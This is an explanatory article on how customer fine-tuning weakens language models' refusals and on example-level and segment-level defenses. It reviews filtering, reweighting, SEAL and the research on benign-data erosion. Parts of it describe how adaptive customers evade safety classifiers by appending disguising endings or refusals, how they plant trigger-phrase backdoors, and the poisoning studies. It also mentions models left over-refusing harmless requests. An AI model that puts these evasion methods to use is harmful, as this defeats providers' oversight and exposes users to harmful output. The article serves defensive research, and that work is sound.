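# Segment-level and example-level defenses for keeping a model aligned through customer fine-tuning

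## How a customer fine-tuning job works and where a defense can act

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller body of data, usually to fit it to one task, tone or format. Several large companies sell this as a service. A customer uploads examples, each containing a prompt and the desired response, and the provider trains a version of its own model on them and serves the result. The customer needs no special hardware and never handles the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the uploaded examples do change them. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests before offering them for fine-tuning, and a customer's examples can weaken or remove those refusals, sometimes without the customer intending or noticing it.

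Proposed defenses differ in how much text they treat as one unit. An example-level defense keeps, drops, or weights each example as a whole. A segment-level defense can treat parts of a single response differently. Whether a segment-level defense protects better depends on what data customers send and whether they are trying to defeat the defense.

### What training changes

Models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the data. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1, about 0.5 when it is 0.6, and about 3 when it is 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, which makes each token in the data more likely when similar text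 comes before it. When the data are prompts with model responses, developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard two-stage pipeline. In the alignment stage, the provider trains the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, such as a question about making a bomb answered with a one-line apology. In the fine-tuning stage, the provider trains the aligned model on whatever data the customer submitted. Both stages update the same model by the same rule, so nothing in the pipeline prevents the customer's data from undoing the model's tendency to refuse.

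### From upload to served model

A fine-tuning job at OpenAI starts with a file of at least ten examples, according to its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. The customer picks a base model and launches the job, which can take minutes or hours. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. The customer then calls the tuned model by name, like any other model.

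Few customers can still create fine-tuning jobs at OpenAI. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed job creation to organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 to those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose this ability on January 6, 2027, though their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

Other large providers still offer fine-tuning. As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B for supervised fine-tuning, although Microsoft had warned that training on GPT-4o could end as early as the end of September. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which covers a service run by Amazon's cloud arm, listed Amazon's own Nova models, seven Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude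 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Google offers supervised fine-tuning, described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, and reinforcement learning fine-tuning for newer models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, described in *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

A provider can screen the customer's file for harmful content before training starts. Microsoft checks it for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, as described in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (2025). If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the whole job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. AWS also runs automated tests, and its *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for jobs whose material may conflict with Anthropic's terms.

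Rejecting a whole file is a crude defense. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed a check for violence because of data her organization's classifier needed to learn from. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer complained that the company had rejected a training file as unsafe even though OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged none of the entries. Both are customers' accounts of their own cases, so they don't show how often screening goes wrong.

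After training, the provider can test the tuned model. As of June 2026, OpenAI assessed each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm, and blocked deployment if too many answers in any one category failed. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and withholds it if harmful output exceeds an acceptable rate. Google Cloud lets customers add an automatic evaluation after tuning. Unlike screening, a behavioral test can catch lost refusals whatever caused them, including data that looked harmless, but only on the kinds of prompt the tester included.

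Monitoring begins once the model is in use. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that AWS may run classifiers for harmful content on models that customers had tuned through Bedrock. The November text for AWS's European cloud still provides for automated abuse detection but does not mention tuned models. Its special rules for storing traffic cover most of OpenAI's models and two recent Claude models, none of which was on Bedrock's July list of models for fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can block individual end users and, after repeated violations, cut off a whole organization. The filters described in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* block harmful output but do not directly influence the model's behavior, so they do not restore refusals that a model has lost.

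Nguyen and colleagues sort the research defenses by the same timeline. Some harden the model before the customer's data arrive, some change the training run, and some repair the model afterwards. The commercial checks described above mostly pass or reject a whole file or a whole model. Defenses that weigh examples or tokens act during the training run, which allows much finer control.

### One loss with adjustable weights

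Most of these training-time defenses fit a single formula. The total loss is a sum over examples *i* and, within each response, over tokens *j*:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<j})\bigr]$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_{ij}$ is the *j*-th token of the response, $y_{i,<j}$ is the response before that token, and $p_\theta$ is the probability from the model with weights $\theta$. The model conditions on the prompt, but the loss has no terms for predicting the prompt's tokens. The factor $w_{ij}$ sets how strongly training pushes the model toward $y_{ij}$, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning sets it to 1 for every response token.

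An example-level defense can use a different factor for each example but must apply the same factor to every token in a response, so $w_{ij} = w_i$ for every *j*. Setting $w_i$ to zero drops the example. A segment-level defense lets $w_{ij}$ vary with *j*. Loss masking sets $w_{ij}$ to zero for chosen tokens but leaves them in the context $y_{i,<j}$, so the model still conditions on them when it predicts later tokens.

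Segment-level loss masking is already routine. Microsoft, for example, lets customers give each assistant message in a multi-turn conversation a weight of 0 or 1, so the segment being masked is a whole message. But because the customer sets these weights, they offer no protection against the customer.

Suppose a 300-token response gives good advice except for 30 tokens in the middle that explain something harmful. An aligned model will tend to assign those tokens low probability. If, for illustration, it gives each of them a probability of 0.05 and each harmless token a probability of 0.6, the harmful tokens make up 10% of the response but about 39% of its cross-entropy loss.

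| Treatment | Factor $w_{ij}$ | Loss from 270 harmless tokens | Loss from 30 harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the example | 1 for all | 138 | 90 |
| Give it a low common weight | 0.1 for all | 13.8 | 9 |
| Drop the example | 0 for all | 0 | 0 |
| Mask the harmful tokens | 1 for harmless, 0 for harmful | 138 | 0 |

If the whole response is kept at full weight, the harmful passage makes up a tenth of the tokens and 39% of the loss. Giving every token the same lower weight reduces the loss from both harmful and harmless tokens, but the harmful share stays at 39% because an example-level weight can't change the proportions inside a response. Dropping the response removes the harm but also discards nine harmless tokens for every harmful one. Masking does best in the table, which assumes that somebody knows exactly which 30 tokens are harmful. If a detector finds only 20 of them, the other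 ten still add 30 to the loss. The harmless tokens after the masked passage also still train the model to continue smoothly from text it should never have written.

Some defenses also add a penalty to the loss. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), for instance, lowers the factor on a suspect stretch of text and penalizes the KL divergence there, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. Masking only stops the model from being trained to predict a token, whereas this penalty pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior.

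### Three customers

A defense's task depends on who uploads the data. In the simplest case, the customer uploads harmless data, such as recipes, support tickets or math problems. Screening correctly flags nothing, but training on this data may still weaken the model's refusals, an effect known as benign-data erosion. A defense that works by finding harmful text can't prevent this.

A careless customer uploads harmful examples by mistake, perhaps because nobody read all of the chat logs first. The harmful passages aren't disguised, so a decent safety classifier (a model that judges whether a prompt and response are safe) should find most of them. The important measures are then how many harmful passages the classifier misses and how much good data the provider discards.

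The adaptive customer knows or guesses the defense and shapes the data to defeat it. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* covers two ways to do this. The customer can plant a trigger phrase in the prompts, so that the tuned model misbehaves only when the phrase appears. The customer can also add text to harmful responses to fool the classifier. One harmless-sounding ending raised the share of harmful examples that a classifier wrongly passed from 3% to 34%. When Microsoft's screening rejects a job, Microsoft names the categories that failed and does not charge for the job, which helps honest customers repair their files but also helps adaptive customers test disguises.

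Papers often describe customers by the share of harmful examples in the file, which blurs the difference between a careless customer and an adaptive one. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, a share below about 5% represents well-meaning users and 100% represents the worst malicious user. Nguyen and colleagues mix harmful examples into benign data and acknowledge that the user may have included them on purpose or by accident. The share is a poor guide to intent, because a customer who wants to pass for careless can keep it low. A good result at 5% is evidence that a defense handles undisguised mistakes, and a good result at 100% is evidence that it handles a large volume of harmful examples, but neither tests it against a customer who has studied the defense.

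### What the usual measures count

Researchers usually judge safety by sending the tuned model a fixed list of harmful requests. One such list, HEx-PHI, is organized by the kinds of use that providers' policies forbid. Its breadth is useful, but its plain requests will not contain an adaptive customer's secret trigger phrase, so a model with a planted trigger can pass. It also misses emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrow flawed data starts giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. AdvBench, which researchers first built to test jailbreaks, consists mostly of short, blunt instructions. A model can refuse all of those and still help when a request is longer or includes a plausible excuse.

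The result is normally a single percentage. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. Some papers instead report a safety score, where higher is safer. Both measures can count a vague paragraph the same as a set of working instructions. The figure also depends on who or what decides that an answer is harmful. Some researchers check only for stock refusal phrases, so a useless, rambling answer that contains none counts as a successful attack.

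Evaluations of a defense also need to measure task accuracy, because a provider could keep a model safe by letting it learn nothing from the customer's data. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* reports accuracy on MMLU and ARC-C, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Those scores would reveal general damage to the model, but a defense that ignored the customer's data altogether would also score well. Nguyen and colleagues measure accuracy on the customer's own task, which is closer to what the customer is paying for. When they trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with harmful examples fixed at 20% of the data, larger files raised accuracy and made the model less safe. A comparison between defenses therefore needs both accuracy and safety from the same run. Neither measure covers harmless requests that the tuned model has started to refuse.

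A safety score may not come out the same twice. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and a fine-tuned model depends on its random seed and on the number of passes through the data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets, and found that fine-tuning makes safety evaluations less consistent. If two papers each trained their defense once and the scores differ by a few points, the difference is weak evidence that either defense is safer.

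## Why harmless-looking data can weaken refusals

The first evidence that harmless-looking data can weaken refusals came from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass through the data, they sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Training on Alpaca raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. Training on a hundred openly harmful examples raised the share to 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama-2.

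Qi and colleagues guessed at two possible causes. The models may have been forgetting their safety training as they learned something new, or training to be helpful may have worked against their tendency to refuse. They also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama-2 less safe.

### The most damaging examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some harmless examples do more damage than others. They ranked examples by similarity to a few openly harmful ones, using representations (the model's internal state at the end of an example) for one ranking and gradients (how training on an example would change the weights) for the other. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 examples and tested it on AdvBench.

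When He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 random Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 13%. It was 71% with the 100 examples whose representations were closest to those of harmful data, and 67% with the 100 whose gradients were closest. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave similar rates. Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems. Format also mattered by itself, since rewriting the answers in the random set as lists raised the rate from 13% to 56%.

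Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, did similar damage without using harmful examples as a guide. They looked for outliers, on the theory that ordinary safe data lie within the range that alignment covers and unusual examples push the weights out of it. Their first ranking mostly picked very short answers, and models trained on those gave harmful but terse replies. Correcting for length fixed this. On the same scale of 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and 3.47 after training on 100 outliers. The method of He and colleagues scored 3.52. Training on a file of about 2,000 Dolly examples was clearly more harmful when outliers made up just 1% of it.

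### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes another cause. Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. If a customer's data includes answers to such requests, training on it moves the model from refusing to complying, just as training on harmful answers to harmful requests would. This weakens the model's safety if the change carries over to harmful requests.

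In one experiment, researchers reworded harmless instructions so that the model became more likely to refuse them, and kept the original answers. A safety classifier removed the roughly 9% of examples that it judged harmful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 34% of the reworded prompts before training and 2% afterwards. It also became more willing to answer harmful requests. Its average harmfulness grade on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.82, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples and 4.64 after training on openly harmful ones. The three training sets ranked in the same order for two smaller models. By a cruder measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 94%.

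The change did not always carry over. In a simpler experiment, Wang, Hu and colleagues added alarming words to harmless prompts and varied their number and position:

| Words added | Harmless prompts refused before training | Harmful requests answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| Four, in a block at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One, scattered | 33% | 11% |

The first two rows use the same words and answers, and the model initially refused about equally often in both. The proposed explanation is that a model can learn to ignore words that always appear in the same place, which leaves its general tendency to refuse intact, but it can't use this shortcut when the words are scattered. The last row shows that removing the shortcut achieves little if the model rarely refused to begin with. Each row comes from a single training run, but the gap between 5% and 69% is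 too large to easily attribute to chance.

They also made four versions of the same 100 examples, keeping the answers identical but making the prompts increasingly likely to be refused. As the initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the harmfulness grade after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03.

If the move from refusing to complying causes the damage, a model trained to refuse the same reworded prompts should stay safe. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained two models this way as an important control. Both refused harmful requests, but one also refused every harmless request in a separate test, and the other refused two-thirds of them. A model that refuses this often would pass any safety test, so the researchers call the question unresolved.

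### Testing the explanations

These studies suggest three causes: closeness to harmful data, departure from safe data, and a learned move from refusing to complying. The argument for closeness rests on an approximation. If training takes one small step of size $\eta$ on a customer's example $z$, the loss on a harmful example $h$ falls by about

$$\ell(h;\theta) - \ell(h;\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(h;\theta)\rangle$$

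where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product on the right is positive, and learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely.

The simple version of this account conflicts with He and colleagues' own results. When they ranked Alpaca examples only by how close their gradients were to those of harmful data, fine-tuning on the 100 least similar examples produced an attack success rate of 53%, against 47% for the 100 most similar. With Dolly the figures were 48% and 5%. The theory predicts the opposite order. The ranking worked only when they also counted distance from safe replies to the same harmful requests. The combined score measures whether an example pushes the model toward answering those requests or refusing them, which is close to the explanation that Wang, Hu and colleagues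 later proposed.

Whether the damage comes from departure from safe data is harder to test. Guan and colleagues rank examples by the squared length of each example's own gradient, which measures how strongly the example pushes on the weights, but not the direction of the push or the example's distance from safe data. Their experiments therefore show that examples with large gradients do damage, but the reason remains a conjecture.

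Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, report a result that fits poorly with the conjecture that distance from safe data is the problem. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on different sets of 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned each copy on Alpaca. The copy whose safety examples most resembled Alpaca ended with a harmfulness score of 45%, compared with 40% for the copy whose examples least resembled it. If the conjecture were right, resemblance should have lowered the score. The gap is small, though, and safety-training examples are only one kind of safe data.

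The most direct test comes from Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released and two versions with extra safety training. They fine-tuned each on 100 random Alpaca examples, and also on the 100 examples that the earlier ranking methods would consider least dangerous. Before fine-tuning, the released model's attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 6%, and the other two were at 0%. Afterwards the rates were:

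| Model | 100 random examples | 100 ranked safest by similarity to harmful gradients | 100 ranked safest by outlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76% | 53% | 67% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83% | 54% | 62% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 63% | 55% | 71% |

Choosing the supposedly safest examples for fine-tuning helped in five of six cases, by as much as 29 points, but every model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Refusals weaken even without particularly damaging examples, though such examples make the problem worse.

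The random examples are also a problem for the refusing-to-complying account. In a sample of 200 ordinary Alpaca prompts, Wang, Hu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 3%. A random hundred would therefore contain about three examples that train the model to comply where it would have refused, and it is hard to see how three could raise the attack success rate from 6% to 76%. The account explains how a specially built file weakens refusals, but it explains much less of the effect of ordinary customer data, such as recipes.

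Guo and colleagues argue instead that the model can still recognize harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disturbs the last few layers, which turn recognition into refusal. They found that signals favoring refusal still built up inside the fine-tuned model, but stronger signals favoring compliance outweighed them. They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of its original preference for refusing. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token, regardless of what went wrong in earlier layers. The ease of restoring refusals is better evidence. After the model was trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. A fault near the output would also fit other evidence that the damage is concentrated in the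 first tokens of a response.

### How hard the training pushes

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers train their models. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the erosion. By adjusting step size, batch size and similar settings, they cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate after training on Dolly from 16% to under 5%, with similar performance on ordinary instructions. The data still mattered, since the rate was 0% with 15,000 examples from ORCA, another general instruction collection. ORCA was also slightly more similar to a set of safety data than Dolly or Alpaca was, the opposite of the pattern in Hsiung and colleagues' work. But all the similarities were so low that Kim and colleagues doubt they explain much.

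Guo and colleagues' results partly agree. The figures in their table come from full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, the released Llama model's rate after 100 Alpaca examples was 2% instead of about 75%. It rose to 45% after 5,000 examples. *Safety Offset Learning* used LoRA for all its training, which probably explains why ordinary Alpaca data did so little harm there.

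Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut the Llama model's MMLU score from 69% to 55%, which suggests that the training was harsh. But harsh training can't fully explain the weaker refusals, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost under five points on MMLU in the same test and its attack success rate still rose from 7% to 64%.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of three models during fine-tuning on harmless Dolly or Alpaca data. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model on openly harmful data and treated the resulting change in its weights as a "danger direction". During the harmless fine-tuning, the models' weights moved steadily in that direction. Safety often declined slowly at first and then collapsed.

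The same researchers checked whether the earlier rankings could predict damage across a whole dataset. They ranked the examples, took 1,000 from each of five risk levels and trained a separate model on each group. If a ranking works, each lower-risk group should cause less damage than the one above it. This happened in one of twelve tests for the two scores from He and colleagues, and in none of six for the outlier score. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the group that the gradient score rated most dangerous led to an attack success rate of 3%, while the middle group led to 39%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival score, but a biased comparison is unlikely to explain failures this large.

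A score computed before training may miss harm that develops later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose that refusals depend on a few directions in weight space, and that the first training steps avoid them. The curvature of the customer's loss can still bend the path toward those directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the distance moved along them after training time $t$ grows at least in proportion to $\gamma t^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the strength of the bending. The harm to alignment grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by a sharpness $\lambda$, so it grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$. Alignment would seem unchanged for a while and then fall suddenly.

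The proof covers only early training, and the measurements of Wang, Zhang and colleagues match it only partly. Qwen3-8B's safety did fall late and fast, but its weights moved toward danger fastest at the start, whereas the theory predicts that this movement speeds up. The danger direction they measured may not be the one in the theory, so the mismatch is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the theory.

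### Nothing for a content classifier to flag

Whatever the mechanism, a classifier that reads the customer's text finds almost nothing to flag. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged none of the reworded examples in *Safety Offset Learning* and 0.6% of the ordinary Alpaca examples. Guan and colleagues ran their outliers through two commercial moderation tools, which flagged them far less often than openly harmful examples.

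Scoring segments instead of whole examples doesn't help such a classifier. If it finds no harmful passage, every $w_{ij}$ stays at 1, and a segment-level defense runs ordinary fine-tuning, as an example-level one does. Data that cause emergent misalignment are different, since they contain bad advice or other flaws that a careful enough reader could find.

A provider could also run the original model on the customer's prompts and see which harmless ones it refuses. That would have caught only about a third of the reworded prompts, and it would flag nothing in a file of recipes. Gradient-based filtering measures an example's effect on the weights instead of its wording, but Guo and colleagues' table suggests that it is limited too, because models' refusals weakened even when every example came from the end of the ranking that a filter would keep.

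Adding safety examples doesn't require finding the damaging ones. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lowered the rate of worst-grade answers from 32% to between 20% and 22%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues had more success adding theirs after the harmful effect had set in. Ten were enough to repair a model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. The researchers tested the repaired models mainly on exam-style questions, which would not show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests. That can happen easily, as it did with the two models that Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on refusals.

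## Filtering and reweighting whole examples

An example-level defense needs a score for each example and a rule that turns the score into a weight. A provider can get the score from a text classifier, from a trial training run that shows which examples conflict with safe data, or from the example's gradient. The usual rule keeps or drops each example. A provider can also keep every example and lower the weight of suspicious ones as training proceeds.

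### Dropping what a classifier flags

The simplest filter runs a safety classifier over every prompt and response and deletes the examples it flags before training. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested this with two classifiers, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. The tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and PureBad, a set of openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. The researchers also altered the harmful responses to fool each classifier. They added an ending that denied the response contained anything harmful to fool Granite Guardian, and a one-line refusal to fool Llama Guard.

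| Training | Harmful examples missed | AdvBench safety score | HEx-PHI safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 90.19% | 75.45% |
| No filter | 100% | 3.27% | 4.85% |
| Granite Guardian | 3% | 79.23% | 56.36% |
| Llama Guard | 18% | 56.35% | 40.61% |
| Llama Guard, altered responses | 22% | 26.92% | 19.09% |
| Granite Guardian, altered responses | 34% | 14.81% | 3.63% |

PureBad has only 100 examples, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so the percentage a filter misses is also the number of harmful examples left in training. Ten passes over three missed examples made the model 11 points worse on AdvBench and 19 points worse on HEx-PHI. The filter that missed 34 did no better on HEx-PHI than no filter.

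Altering the responses raised Llama Guard's misses only from 18 to 22, yet the AdvBench score fell by more than half, so the number of misses doesn't fully explain the drop. The four extra examples may have been unusually damaging, the added refusals may have changed what the model learned, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

An all-harmful file is also an odd test of a filter, because filtering leaves almost nothing to train on and the model stays close to the original. A careless customer's file is mostly good data, so the model still trains on most of it. When the researchers replaced 5% of GSM8K, a set of math problems, with harmful examples and filtered the file with Granite Guardian, the model scored 55% on AdvBench and 42% on HEx-PHI. Both scores are lower than in the all-harmful test, although the classifier was the same and the share of harmful data was far smaller.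 Training on math may itself have weakened the refusals, or the longer run may have given the missed examples more effect. Separating the two would require a run on clean math problems. The filter still helped a lot, since the model trained without it scored about 5% on both tests. It didn't hurt math accuracy either, which was 34.7% with the filter and 33.0% without it. But math problems look nothing like harmful requests, so this result is weak evidence of how many good examples a filter would delete from a file of medical or security questions.

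Adding safe examples made a large difference. In another test, the researchers combined math problems, harmful examples and safe examples in a ratio of 9:1:1. Training on the whole mixture without filtering gave safety scores of 90% on AdvBench and 74% on HEx-PHI. Filtering raised these to 94% and 83%. Very few safe examples may be enough. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), further training on a single safety example restored models to their original level of safety, regardless of how many harmful examples they had been trained on. Using more safety examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably reduced performance on the customer's task.

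A second classifier might also help. The ending that raised Granite Guardian's misses from 3% to 34% raised Llama Guard's only from 18% to 19%. A provider that dropped everything either one flagged would have missed at most 19% of those altered examples, but it would also have dropped every harmless example that either flagged by mistake. A larger classifier from the same family was less effective, as the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian still missed 22%.

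### How many harmful examples get through

Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, of which 500 are harmful, and the classifier flags no harmless ones by mistake. The number of harmful examples left in training is 500 times the miss rate:

| Miss rate | Harmful examples removed | Harmful examples left | Share of the filtered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 485 | 15 | 0.16% |
| 18% | 410 | 90 | 0.94% |
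| 34% | 330 | 170 | 1.8% |

Even the worst of these filters leaves a file that is more than 98% harmless. That may not be good enough, because much of the evidence suggests that safety depends on the number of harmful examples as well as their share of the data.

In the broadest study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a few malicious documents. These documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The number of malicious documents needed stayed nearly constant, even though the largest training set had over 40 times as many tokens as the smallest. They found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

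Backdoors may be a special case. Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the triggered response. A general loss of refusals doesn't depend on a trigger, so other training data might counteract it more easily.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that adding clean data can strengthen a planted behavior as well as weaken it. As a harmless stand-in for such a behavior, the researchers tried to train models to answer Michael in German. Gemma-3-4B never did so after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, even with longer training. Yet in one run that mixed 2,500 poisoned examples with 97,500 clean ones, the rate reached 92%. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough to affect Qwen3-8B but 400 were not. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned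 example. With 1,500, the effect survived even among 400,000 clean examples. By this standard, all three leaks in the table might be too small to matter, but a model may need many more examples to learn such an arbitrary habit than to stop refusing. Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples, without any clean data, to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

The effect of adding more ordinary harmful data varies widely between studies. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on files of 1,000 examples with no defense during fine-tuning. The share of harmful answers rose from 2% with clean data to 11% with 50 harmful examples and 28% with 250. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), an undefended model had a harmful score of 66.5 when 5% of the data was harmful and 70.5 when 30% was. A filter that caught five of every six harmful examples in the 30% file would have left about 7% of the remaining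 data harmful, so it would hardly have improved the score. Whether a partial filter helps depends on how close the model already is to the point where more harmful data makes no difference.

Nguyen and colleagues found that larger files made models less safe even though 20% of the data was always harmful, which also suggests that the number of harmful examples matters. One version of the test used a model that Booster, an earlier defense, had hardened before fine-tuning. The model gave harmful answers to under 2% of requests after fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of them harmful, and to 44% after fine-tuning on 2,500, 500 of them harmful. The number of training steps also grew fivefold, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the harmful examples alone. For a provider, the effect is much the same either way, because larger files usually mean longer training.

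The math experiment in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* is the closest direct test of the table's first row. It used the same proportion of harmful data, 5%, and a classifier that also missed 3% of harmful examples. The model ended 35 points below its original AdvBench score. A 3% miss rate was therefore too high in that test without added safe data, even if some of the loss came from the math problems. The number of harmful examples that a classifier misses also grows with the size of the file. At the same proportions, a file of 100,000 examples would leave 150 harmful ones instead of 15. To leave no more than three of the original 500 harmful examples, a classifier would need a miss rate of 0.6% or less.

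### Learning which examples to keep

A fixed classifier applies one idea of harm to every customer's file. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, instead train a new selector for each file, using a separate set of safe examples as a guide. The selector has one adjustable number for every example in the customer's file. The method, also called SEAL, sets these numbers by solving one optimization problem inside another, an approach known as bilevel optimization:

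$$\min_{\omega}\; \sum_k \ell(\theta_\omega;\, s_k) \quad\text{where } \theta_\omega \text{ minimizes}\quad \sum_i w_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;\, z_i)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary fine-tuning with a weight on each example. The selector's parameters $\omega$ give example $z_i$ the weight $w_i(\omega)$, and training finds the model $\theta_\omega$ that best fits the weighted examples. The outer problem, on the left, adjusts $\omega$ to improve that model's fit to the safe examples $s_k$. An example should therefore lose weight if learning it makes the model worse on safe data.

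Solving this exactly would mean fine-tuning the model again for every set of weights. SEAL approximates the answer by training two copies of the model side by side. One copy, $\theta$, learns from both the safe data and the weighted customer data, and the other, $\hat\theta$, learns from the customer data only. After each step, SEAL compares their losses on a customer example $z_j$ and updates the selector:

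$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\bigl[\ell(\theta; z_j) - \ell(\hat\theta; z_j)\bigr]\,\nabla w_j(\omega)$$

If the copy whose training included safe data fits the example worse, the bracketed term is positive and the example moves down the ranking; otherwise, a better fit moves it up. Once the selector is trained, the provider keeps a fixed share of the file, usually the top 80%, and fine-tunes on it normally.

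To save memory, Shen and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments. It drops the second copy by assuming that a large enough model could fit every customer example almost perfectly. This leaves only the loss of the copy that saw safe data. That loss is high for examples that conflict with the safe data, but it can also be high for examples that are just difficult or unusual, so this version may not distinguish the two.

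The main test used 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples. GPT-4 compared each tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole file. It preferred the SEAL-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to HEx-PHI prompts 69% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on a random 80% of the file. Adding a few safety examples to the selected data raised the rate to 77%. SEAL therefore improved the answers, but these win rates don't measure how often the models still complied with harmful requests.

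The test also suited the method. About 20% of the file was potentially unsafe, and SEAL dropped 20%. The safe examples came from the same collection as the file's ordinary instructions, so a selector could do well just by recognizing examples from that collection. When Shen and colleagues trained another model, Merlinite-7B, on only 20% of the data, random selection improved safety by 15.2%, slightly more than SEAL's 14.2% to 14.5%. With that much data removed, most of the benefit seems to have come from training on less data.

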